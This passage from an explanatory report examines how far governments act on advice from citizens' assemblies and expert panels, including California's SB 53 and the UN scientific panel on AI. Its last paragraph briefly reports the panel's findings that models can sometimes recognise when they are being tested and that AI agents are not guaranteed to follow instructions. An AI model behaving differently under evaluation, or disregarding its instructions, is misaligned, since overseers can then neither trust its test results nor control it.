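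They then estimated how the chance of full implementation depended on the proposal, holding other factors constant:

| Type of proposal | Chance of full implementation |
|---|---|
| Low cost | 49% |
| High cost | 24% |
| Did not challenge existing policy | 42% |
| Challenged existing policy | 26% |
| Politicians and civil servants both strongly in favour | 46% |
| Only one group, or neither, strongly in favour | 17% |

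The town's size, wealth and experience with public participation made no clear difference. Official support may look more important here than it was, because the researchers learned about it partly from interviews held at least three years later, and officials are likely to remember having supported a project, such as a playground, if it was built.

The proposals most likely to be adopted are also the weakest evidence that governments defer to citizens. If a proposal is cheap, fits current policy and has officials' support, the town hall might well have adopted it anyway. Adopting an expensive and unwelcome proposal would be much better evidence of influence, but such proposals usually fail. As far as findings from Spanish town halls apply to Congress, a recommendation to limit the growth of AI capabilities would start at a disadvantage, because it would challenge existing policy and could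 be costly.

### Ireland

Supporters of citizens' assemblies most often point to Ireland, where two assemblies came before major referendums. In 2013 a convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended same-sex marriage, and 62 per cent of voters approved it in 2015. On the same day, 73 per cent rejected the convention's proposal to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates.

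Parliament set up the assembly on abortion in July 2016, with 99 citizens, a chair appointed by the government, and no politicians. It gave the assembly five subjects, and the first, abortion, took up five weekends. Since 1983 the constitution had given the "unborn" a right to life equal to the mother's, which ruled out abortion in almost all cases. In April 2017, 87 per cent of the members voted against keeping this clause as it was, and 64 per cent wanted abortion to be lawful for any reason, at least in early pregnancy.

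A committee of both houses of parliament examined the assembly's report and accepted most of it. The committee recommended allowing abortion on request up to 12 weeks but rejected the assembly's proposal to allow later abortions for serious but non-fatal fetal abnormalities. On 25 May 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters agreed to replace the constitutional ban with a clause that lets parliament regulate abortion, much as the assembly had suggested. Parliament passed the 12-week law that December.

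The assembly probably did little to persuade voters directly, since about three-quarters of them told an exit poll that they had always known how they would vote. It more plausibly influenced politicians. Polls in 2016 suggested that most people wanted abortion to be legal only in limited cases, such as rape, and many politicians had expected the assembly to propose something similar. It recommended a far more liberal law, and the committee hearings gave party leaders a reason to change their minds in public. Ireland might well have held a referendum without the assembly, because the campaign against the ban was already strong, but a government acting alone would probably have offered voters a more restrictive law.

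Voters rejected the next constitutional amendments that followed an assembly. In 2021 an assembly on gender equality made 45 recommendations, three of which called for the constitution to refer explicitly to gender equality, protect families not based on marriage, and replace a 1937 clause about women's "life within the home". The government put two amendments to voters on 8 March 2024. Although most of the parties in parliament supported both, 67.7 per cent voted against the family amendment and 73.9 per cent against the care amendment, which would have replaced the 1937 clause.

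The amendments followed the assembly's aims more closely than its wording. On families, the government kept the main idea but chose the phrase "durable relationships", and opponents asked which relationships would count. It weakened the proposal on care. The assembly had wanted to oblige the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care in the home and the wider community, and a parliamentary committee had drafted wording along those lines. Under the government's version, the state would only "strive" to support care between family members. The government also dropped the clause on gender equality.

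The defeat therefore does not clearly show what voters thought of the assembly's proposals. Some disability campaigners opposed the care amendment because it promised too little, while many conservatives did not want to change the old text at all. Nobody knows whether the assembly's own wording would have passed. But the result does show that politicians cannot assume the public agrees with a proposal just because 99 citizens supported something like it three years earlier.

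### The French convention on the end of life

Macron called another convention in 2022, on assisted dying, despite the complaints about the climate convention. Its 184 members met for 27 days between December 2022 and April 2023 and heard more than sixty speakers. About 76 per cent of those who voted wanted France to allow some form of assisted dying. The largest group, about 40 per cent, wanted patients to choose between taking a lethal substance themselves and having someone else administer it. The members also asked for much better palliative care.

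France's parliament took more than three years to pass the laws. Macron dissolved the National Assembly in June 2024 while it was debating a first bill, and the government later split the subject into two bills. The palliative care bill passed almost unanimously in May 2026. The assisted dying bill needed three readings because the two chambers disagreed, according to *La loi sur l'aide à mourir* (2026), and the National Assembly adopted it on 15 July 2026. The Constitutional Council upheld the law with some reservations on 14 August, as RTL's *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions* (2026) reported, and the law was signed four days later.

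Patients cannot use the law until the government issues decrees on the procedure and on a commission to oversee it, according to *Loi n° 2026-794 du 18 août 2026* (AP-HP, 2026), a summary from the Paris public hospitals. Lombard (2026), in *Lois sur la fin de vie*, expects this to happen in 2027. Patients will generally have to take the substance themselves, so the law is more restrictive than the largest group in the convention wanted.

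*France legalises assisted dying following a citizens’ assembly*, published by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for more direct democracy, correctly says that the law came after the convention. It is much harder to say whether the convention caused the law. France's ethics council had already accepted in its Opinion 139 of September 2022 that the law could allow assisted dying under strict conditions. Lombard traces the law on palliative care to that opinion's first recommendation. In the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du lundi 16 février 2026* (2026), a speaker lists the convention alongside nearly ten reports. Macron had also promised a national debate on the subject before the convention met, and polls had shown for years that most French people favoured a change.

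The convention could still have helped bring the bill back after the 2024 dissolution. A government with many other problems might have dropped the subject, but supporters could remind it that a large majority of the ordinary citizens in the convention had asked for a law after months of study. To test this, researchers would need to interview the ministers and officials who decided to revive the bill, as Pfeffer's team did for climate policy.

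### Denmark's consensus conferences

Denmark consulted lay people about new technology long before any of these assemblies met. In 1987 its Board of Technology, a technical office with close links to parliament, held a "consensus conference" on gene technology in industry and agriculture. About fifteen volunteers prepared over two weekends, questioned experts in public for several days, and wrote a report that had to be acceptable to all of them. The board found the volunteers through newspaper advertisements, so the panel was not a citizens' assembly in the strict sense.

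A Danish lay panel had doubts about genetically modified animals, and parliament soon decided not to fund research on them under its new biotechnology programme. Few lay groups have influenced decisions on a technology so directly. At a second conference, in 1989, a panel considered the mapping of the human genome and warned about employers and insurers using genetic information. Denmark restricted both uses in the 1990s.

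But parliament may have needed little persuading. It had passed one of the world's first and strictest gene technology laws in 1986, a year before the first conference, when opposition parties could often outvote the minority government on environmental questions. The panel gave sceptics in parliament a specific proposal while parliament was deciding how to spend the research money. It is also easy to decide not to fund something, and no large Danish industry yet depended on modified animals.

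The conferences made the board famous abroad, and other countries copied them, but the Danish state stopped funding the board after 2011. It carried on as an independent foundation that has to find its own clients.

### Can anyone make a government answer?

CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British research centre, suggests that national climate assemblies have had little influence because there is no good way to feed their recommendations into policymaking. If so, better rules for what happens after an assembly should help. Giraudet (2022), who led a study by observers of the French climate convention, also called for firmer commitments on follow-up.

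The simplest rule is to require governments to reply. Scotland's climate law gave ministers six months to respond to the assembly's report, a deadline they met. In Berlin, the minister in charge promised to "comply or explain". Only two of the 51 recommendations that changed a decision came from these two assemblies, although the Berlin government reported that it had at least partly adopted nearly all the proposals it received. Replies would be more informative if governments had to state, for each recommendation, what they would do that they had not already planned.

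Follow-up by legislators looks more promising. The Irish committee on abortion had to examine each proposal in public, and its members would later vote on the bill. In France, the convention's members came back to judge the government's response. *Citizens' Assemblies Can Lead to More Ambitious Climate Policy Decisions*, Pfeffer and Newig's earlier summary of the six-assembly study, lists repeated follow-up meetings among the factors that helped in France. But governments that already intend to act are more likely to agree to such meetings, so the meetings may be more a sign of commitment than a cause of it.

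A government can also promise a referendum in advance. British Columbia did this in 2004, when it asked a citizens' assembly to design a new voting system. In 2005 about 58 per cent of voters supported the assembly's proposal, but the government had set the threshold at 60 per cent, so the old system stayed. The promise prevented politicians from dropping the proposal before a vote, though they still influenced its chances by choosing the threshold. The French climate convention had no such guarantee, and none of the three referendums it wanted took place, including one on making "ecocide", or grave damage to nature, a crime.

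The best statistical evidence favours committing money beforehand. In the Spanish study, proposals from participatory budgets, where the town hall has usually set aside a sum for residents to allocate, had a 51 per cent chance of full implementation, compared with 30 per cent for other processes. Proposals also did better when the process had facilitators, good information and outside consultants. Font and colleagues expected that involving another authority, such as a regional government, would make the town hall more likely to carry out proposals, but found no clear effect. Setting money aside is less useful for a law that would restrict a powerful industry than for a new park or bus shelter, because the state's budget is seldom the main obstacle to such a law.

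East Belgium, a German-speaking community of about 80,000 people, has gone furthest in making follow-up routine. In 2019 its parliament voted unanimously to create a permanent council of 24 citizens, who are chosen by lot and serve for 18 months. The council picks subjects, such as care for the elderly, inclusive schooling and housing, for separate citizens' assemblies and monitors what happens to their recommendations. A parliamentary committee and the responsible minister must discuss each set of recommendations with the assembly's members and give reasons for any they reject. The committee, minister and members meet again later to review progress.

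Because East Belgium has a citizens' council, its government can't decide alone when to consult citizens or which subjects to avoid. The council also keeps asking about recommendations after the press has lost interest. But parliament may reject any recommendation, and the council's effect is hard to measure because there is no similar community without one to compare. East Belgium's parliament also has only 25 members, who can easily meet the citizens whose recommendations they reject, so the same rules might have much less effect in a country of 80 million.

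## How have legislatures used advisory bodies on AI?

Most advice to legislatures on AI is too recent to study the way Pfeffer's team studied climate assemblies. California is the most complete case so far. Its governor vetoed an AI bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts what the state should do instead. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a narrower law that credits their report.

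### The veto and the working group

The vetoed bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut the model down completely and hire an outside auditor. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly, so the governor's view was decisive.

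In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), Governor Gavin Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He promised to look for a better approach with legislators, technology experts, ethicists and academics. The same day, he named three people to lead the work (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). They were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court judge who ran the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

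The choice of Li was open to the charge that Blackburn had made against the White House in 2004. Fortune (2024) reported that Li had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047 and had an AI start-up that had raised $230 million. Yet the group did not advise against regulation. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) called the group's draft principles surprisingly similar to the bill that Newsom had vetoed. Li's past opposition probably made the report more persuasive, because nobody could dismiss it as the work of SB 1047's supporters.

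The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and finished the report in June. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) endorsed no particular bill. They argued that experts still disagreed about the most serious risks, partly because companies disclosed so little, and that the state should therefore begin with laws that produce evidence. They noted that tobacco companies had suppressed research on the harm their products did, but did not accuse AI companies of the same motives. Under the approach they called "trust but verify", companies should disclose what they know about their models, and outsiders should be able to check it.

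A panel can give this kind of advice without seeing companies' internal tests, because it only has to say which information the legislature should demand. But the panel put off until another year the harder question of how much danger to accept.

### What the legislature took from the report

On 9 July 2025, three weeks after the final report, Wiener announced amendments that turned a modest bill, SB 53, into a general law on frontier AI. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said they would write the experts' recommendations into law. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) allows a direct comparison:

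| What the report favoured | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety practices, security and testing before release | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their risk assessments for each new model |
| Disclosure of how companies obtain training data and how people use the models | Nothing new |
| Checks by outside evaluators, with legal protection for independent researchers | Large developers must say how far they involved outside evaluators, but need not involve any; no protection for researchers |
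| Protection for whistleblowers, perhaps including those who report dangers that break no law | Protection for employees responsible for safety risks who report a serious danger or a breach of the act |
| Compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users | Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, and the public may report them |
| Thresholds that do not rest on company size, or on computing power alone | Most duties apply only above both a revenue and a computing threshold |
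| A way to update the thresholds | A state department recommends changes every year, but only the legislature can make them |

The legislature followed the advice most closely on incident reporting. In their report, Bommasani and colleagues advised the state to start with a narrow definition of an incident and widen it with experience. The definition in SB 53 is narrow, mostly covering events that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic damage. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, warn that this threshold, which is much higher than in earlier drafts, could leave governments with too little information. Their criticism carries more weight because Scott Singer was a lead writer of the report and so had some reason to present the law as its successor.

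The legislature departed most from the advice in choosing which companies to cover. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against using company size, because small firms can build influential and risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. They thought that computing power might serve as a simple first filter but predicts risk poorly. SB 53 nevertheless places most of its duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the law therefore does not apply to a small company with a dangerous model, or to a high-revenue company that can train an equally capable model with less computing power.

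Legislators had practical reasons for this choice. A company knows its revenue and can estimate its computing before training starts, but nobody can test a model's dangerous abilities until the model exists. A revenue threshold also reassures start-ups. Still, the law Newsom signed has the feature he had criticised in SB 1047, and his own experts had given him more reasons to be wary of it.

### What fell out on the way

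The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes made to the bill in the final weeks "to address opposition concerns". The changes removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, whistleblower protection for contractors, and the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Several business groups still opposed the bill or wanted more amendments, while the AI company Anthropic supported it.

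Some of these cuts were consistent with the report. Bommasani and colleagues recommended no particular fine and only set out the benefits and drawbacks of including contractors. The loss of the audits matters more, because checking companies' claims was half of "trust but verify". The report's sixth principle calls whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing "key instruments to increase transparency". SB 53's opening findings repeat that sentence almost word for word, but they also leave out third-party evaluations.

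The law omits the independent checks that would let the state verify companies' disclosures. A tally of the report's eight principles would hide this omission and might show seven or eight successes. Almost any bill could claim to satisfy the first principle, which holds that policy should balance the technology's benefits against its risks.

### Would California have done it anyway?

Much of SB 53 did not depend on the report. MultiState describes the version that Wiener introduced in early 2025 as largely a whistleblower bill, so the whistleblower provisions predate the report. SB 1047 had included written safety protocols and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The legislature had already voted for audits and a shutdown requirement, so it hardly needed experts to convince it that companies should publish their safety plans. New York's legislature passed a similar transparency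 bill in 2025 without a report from a governor's working group.

The report more plausibly affected the governor. Newsom had asked for it, and he would have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed its main lines. When he signed the law, the California Governor's Office called the law "responsive to the recommendations in the report" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) and printed an endorsement from all three leaders of the working group. By Pfeffer's test, such praise is weak evidence. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener also credited the group in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, but Wiener then needed Newsom, who had convened the group, to sign the bill.

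Another possible explanation is that SB 53 was mild enough for Newsom to sign without any report. It makes no company liable for harm its models cause, and it requires neither a shutdown mechanism nor an audit. The votes suggest that it was easier to support than SB 1047 only at first. The Senate passed the early version by 37 to 0, but LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows a final vote of 29 to 8, almost the same as for SB 1047. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to ask the governor's staff what they would have advised him to do with the same bill and no report.

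A clause in SB 53 on how the Department of Technology recommends new thresholds is better evidence of an effect. It requires the department to consider whether a developer can know in advance that the law will apply to it, how complicated this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Bommasani and colleagues had proposed the same three considerations, calling them "determination time", "measurability" and "external verifiability". Legislators are unlikely to have arrived at all three by themselves. The clause changes no company's duties today, but it could affect which companies the law covers in a few years. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

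The National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the federal government, had earlier recommended a similar incident reporting system, and some of the people who wrote that recommendation later helped write the California report. Advice can therefore influence a legislature other than the one that received it, and a study of one government's response would miss that influence.

Naming the working group's experts on the day of the veto also let Newsom reject the bill without appearing to reject regulation. The group reported within nine months and a law followed, whereas governments often use commissions to avoid acting on a subject. The delay still meant another year without rules, and the eventual rules were weaker than those the legislature had first passed.

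### Advisers who draft the law themselves

The California group left the drafting to legislators. Congress tried a different arrangement in 2018, when it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the annual defence act. The commission had 15 members. The leading Republican and the leading Democrat on each of six congressional committees chose one member apiece, the defence secretary chose two and the commerce secretary chose one. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it.

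The commission sent Congress recommendations before its final report of March 2021, which came with draft legislative text. Congress put several of the early proposals into the defence act for 2021, including one for a steering committee on emerging technology at the Pentagon. Congress passes this bill every year, so a committee chair who liked a proposal could add it there, and the proposal did not need a majority of its own. The committees that had chosen the commission's members would also handle many of its proposals.

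These advantages do not show that Congress deferred much to the commission, because the armed forces already wanted more AI. Congress was much less willing to follow the commission's advice on funding. The commission wanted spending on non-military AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, but Congress provided far less.

The members' interests were harder to defend, because executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google sat on a body that urged the government to buy and fund more AI. Their knowledge of the technology was a better reason to consult them than to let them draft the text. The commission also resisted openness until 2020, when a federal court ruled in a privacy group's lawsuit that it had to follow the law on public access to advisory committees.

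Brazil's Senate asked a commission to write an entire bill on AI. In September 2021, the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had passed a short bill that consisted mostly of general principles. The Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed 18 legal experts in early 2022 to prepare a replacement. They held public hearings and delivered a draft that December, and Pacheco introduced it as Bill 2338 in May 2023. The bill proposed rights for people affected by AI decisions and stricter requirements for riskier systems.

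The lower house's bill is unusually good evidence of what Brazil might have enacted without the jurists. The two texts differ greatly, so the commission probably influenced the Senate's approach. But some of the difference may have come from the European Union, which had proposed its own risk-based law in 2021 that Brazilian lawyers knew well.

The jurists wrote the first draft, but senators worked on the text for another year and a half and made their own changes. The jurists had proposed letting research institutions, journalists, museums and libraries use automated tools to analyse copyrighted works without infringing copyright. The Senate added a duty on AI developers to pay rights holders for the works they use in training. It passed the bill in December 2024. In 2025 the Chamber of Deputies, which must also approve the bill, set up a special committee to examine it.

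A finished draft saves legislators work and determines what they will debate. It also lets advisers settle many small questions that nobody reopens. A commission of lawyers is likely to draft rights and remedies well, but is less likely to notice that a technical definition will soon be out of date.

### The European Union's alerts

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel partly because thresholds go out of date. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the panel can issue an alert about an individual model that poses systemic risk but falls below this threshold. California's Department of Technology, by contrast, can only recommend a new definition once a year and wait for the legislature to act.

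The European Commission, the EU's executive, selects the panel's members. The rules allow up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. They must have expertise in AI and be independent of the companies that develop it. The main weakness, also seen in ethics councils, is that the body that receives the panel's warnings also chooses its members and decides whether they may stay.

The panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It can do so when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk but hasn't been classified that way. The panel must state the facts and its reasons. The Commission can then demand documents from the company, evaluate the model and classify it as posing systemic risk. If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can ultimately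 order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

The Commission may act on an alert from the panel but does not have to, so the panel remains an advisory council. But its advice reaches an official who can use it the same week, without needing a new law or persuading a parliament. The Commission's powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it responds to unwelcome warnings.

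Alerts should make deference easier to study, because each one concerns a named model on a known date and researchers can check whether the AI Office had already opened an inquiry. Alerts that members never sent because they expected the Commission to ignore them will be harder to count.

### Ireland's missing assembly

Citizens have had much less influence on AI law than experts. In Ireland, a joint committee of both houses of parliament spent the second half of 2025 hearing evidence on AI, and its first report made 85 recommendations. SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025) lists among them a citizens' assembly on "Artificial Intelligence Digitalisation and Technology". According to RTÉ's *Committee calls for 'immediate, coordinated, all-of-Government approach' to AI*, the committee also wanted a national register of AI risks and wanted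 to become permanent.

The committee repeated the request for an assembly in its second report, on 9 June 2026. James Geoghegan, the committee's vice-chair, argued in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that earlier assemblies had "generated real momentum for action" on difficult issues. Geoghegan belongs to one of the governing parties, so the demand did not come only from the opposition.

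The government preferred other bodies. In April it had welcomed a report on AI from its standing council on economic and social policy (Department of the Taoiseach, *NESC Report*, 2026). In October the prime minister, Micheál Martin, planned a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair (The Irish Times, *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee*, 2026). A day later he announced a forum on AI's effects in the workplace (The Irish Times, *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach*, 2026). Geoghegan was still proposing an assembly in November (The Irish Times, *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses*, 2026). Eleven months after the committee first asked for an assembly, the government had apparently not agreed to one.

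A forum is a safer way for ministers to consult people because they can choose who attends and need not publish a vote. They may also remember losing two referendums in 2024 after following an assembly's broad aims. The committee's request had the same weakness as the Swiss assembly's task, because a single assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology would have a very broad subject.

*Oireachtas committee members 'sought to water down report on artificial intelligence'* (Brennan, 2026) described a dispute over the committee's third interim report that October. Elected members write these reports, so a softened passage may reflect what a party can support more than the evidence.

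### Snohomish County

In 2026, Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held a citizens' assembly on how local government should use AI. Forty randomly selected residents met over three weekends. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, they worked for more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each. They discussed bias, accuracy, transparency, the environmental impact of data centres, and ways AI might improve county services. They approved 35 of more than 50 draft recommendations with strong consensus.

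The figure of 35 measures agreement among the residents, not uptake. A high approval rate may even be a poor sign, because members can easily agree that a government should use AI transparently without deciding what officials must publish.

The county has two advantages over most governments that consult citizens on AI. It controls its own use of the technology, so it could carry out many proposals by changing a purchasing rule. And according to a local radio report from the previous August, some governments in the state were using AI without any clear policy, so recommendations were less likely to duplicate existing policy. But residents were not asked about the risks of frontier AI, so even a clear success there would give Congress little evidence of how they would judge those risks.

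### Advisory boards in the bills before Congress

The most far-reaching AI bill before Congress in late 2026 would give experts a formal advisory role but little visible power. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September, would create a cabinet-level agency for AI and pause advanced AI development until the agency had rules and a review process in place. An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts would give the agency "independent scientific and technical advice", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office.

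The board's advice could matter a great deal because the ban depends on a difficult technical judgement. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, sets a lower threshold. It includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", any that somebody could easily modify to do so, and any able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Someone has to decide how broad the range must be and which modifications count as easy, and a developer who got the answer wrong could face up to 20 years in prison.

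Sanders and Casar do not specify in their summary who would appoint the board or whether the agency would have to respond to it. Both would affect how well the board fits the description "independent". If the head of the agency chose the members, they would be advising the person who could replace them. If the president chose them, the board might change with each administration, as American ethics councils have. Congress could divide the appointments among its committees, as it did for the National Security Commission, but the companies with the most expertise would then lobby several committees for a seat.

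The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act rely more on regulators than on advisers. An expert who works for such a regulator can see confidential tests and help stop a model, which no member of a part-time board could do. But a regulator's staff answer to its head, and they may find it hard to tell the public that their own agency has misjudged a risk. An outside board could do that if it is allowed to publish its advice and see the evidence behind the agency's decisions.

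The law that led to the Belmont Report required the health secretary to reply to an advisory commission's recommendations. Congress could place the same duty on an agency advised by an AI board. Voters and courts could then see when the agency had overruled its scientists and why.

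## What can the United Nations' scientific panel on AI do?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly created in August 2025. It assesses evidence about AI for all 193 member states but has no power over any of them, and no government is required to respond to it. Its influence depends on whether governments find its reports useful, or at least awkward to ignore.

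### How the panel came about

The idea for the panel came from a temporary group that advised the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, in 2023 and 2024. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, the group spent nearly a year mapping gaps in the international discussion of AI and concluded that governments needed a common scientific basis for that discussion. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) created the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days at which the panel presents its report.

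The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The United States demanded a vote on a different resolution at the same session, but not on this one, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Guterres then invited applications worldwide. More than 2,600 people applied, or about 65 for each seat, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Guterres had to balance regions and sexes, and could choose no more than two people of the same nationality or from the same organisation.

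When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list and voted against it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 votes to two, with Paraguay also voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. The members' three-year terms began on 12 February.

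The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that the United States also objected because it would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and because it considered the selection of members "nontransparent".

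The objection about ceding authority to the panel is weak because the panel has none, although a government that wants to regulate American companies could cite its findings. The complaint about selection is stronger, because governments had to vote on all 40 names together. Ukraine objected to the Russian member because of his links to a state-owned bank, but could express this in the vote only by withholding support from the whole list.

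Supporters argued mainly from fairness. Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, wanted those countries to have a proper say in how the world governs AI. Spain argued that no state could build the necessary rules by itself. The panel also has a practical use, because most governments employ no one who could assess a frontier model, and a ministry in a small country can read the panel's reports for free. The United States gains less because it has its own specialists, and the panel has the weakest backing there. Yet US decisions matter most for frontier AI, since the country hosts about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters.

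### What it may and may not do

The panel must publish one summary report a year and may add shorter "thematic briefs" on subjects it chooses. Its reports should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may explain what is known about a risk or a safeguard but should not tell states which laws to pass. Its co-chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

Under the resolution, the panel analyses existing research. It does not run its own tests, and it has no right to demand documents from companies or governments. The European Union's scientific panel can at least alert an office that has the power to investigate a model. The UN panel also cannot consider military uses of AI, which excludes some of the decisions that states find hardest to reverse. It has no citizens' body alongside it to judge how much risk people would accept.

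The panel's future is uncertain. The resolution provides for support from the UN's existing budget and encourages voluntary donations. In 2027, well before the first members finish their terms, the General Assembly may decide whether the panel's terms of reference should continue.

### Comparison with the climate panel

The best-known body of this kind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. Oweke compares the AI panel with it in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) makes some of the same comparisons but is more critical.

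| | Climate panel | AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Length of cycle | Six to seven years | One year, with briefs in between |
| Who sets the questions | Governments help define them | The panel, within the broad subject of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts |
| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line | The panel itself |
| Who makes the rules of procedure | A meeting of all member governments | The panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs |
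| How it handles members' interests | Confidential disclosure, which a standing committee reviews | Members must disclose interests, but the July 2026 report included no declarations |

The AI panel could hardly have copied the climate panel's timetable. In its first report, it cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If the length doubles every six months, the growth between two reports is:

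One year: 2² = 4 times

Six years: 2¹² = 4,096 times

The second figure is not a forecast, but a report that took six years to write would clearly describe systems that few people still used. Faster reports get less checking. The climate panel's long cycle allows several rounds of review, whereas the AI panel's 40 members wrote their first report in about three months.

Government approval is a harder choice, which Oweke describes as a trade between scientific credibility and political legitimacy. If governments are too involved, people stop trusting the science, and if governments aren't involved at all, they may see no reason to use it. Line-by-line approval lets a government weaken a sentence it dislikes, and Oweke notes that the procedure has become more difficult as climate change has become more politicised. But a government that has accepted a sentence can't easily dispute it afterwards.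 No government has accepted anything in the AI panel's reports, so any government can dismiss a finding without contradicting itself.

Richer countries, at least, chose this design deliberately. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the panel's administration and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence the panel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) offered a possible compromise. It proposed an advisory council that could amend and approve reports by a two-thirds majority if it failed to reach consensus. No single objector could then have blocked a sentence, and the final text would still have had some political backing.

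The governments also failed to agree on detailed working methods, so they left these out of the resolution. On the day of the appointments, Britain urged the members to decide how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided. Tucker and colleagues were still asking for such methods in July. Until the panel publishes them, outsiders can't tell whether a finding reflects the balance of the evidence or how hard its drafters pushed for it.

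### Industry, donors and independence

Governments agreed more readily that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Even so, Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. Other members with commercial ties include the founder of Alibaba's cloud computing business and a co-founder of a Spanish quantum computing company.

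Four people out of 40 could not win a vote, but if the panel looks for wording that nearly everyone can accept, a few determined members can soften a passage about their employers. They may also improve the report, since people who build large AI systems can spot technical mistakes that an academic would miss. Published declarations of interest and a rule on when members must withdraw from a discussion would make it easier to use their expertise without raising suspicions of bias.

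Tucker and colleagues raise similar questions about funding. The panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but does not say how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of improper influence. They do not appear hostile to the panel, since one of the five, Virginia Dignum, sat on the group that first recommended it.

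### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs in March 2026 and released its first report on 1 July. The panel concluded that AI's capabilities were growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, the best score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. Governments mostly see only the safety data that developers choose to share, and models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which act with little supervision, will follow their instructions.

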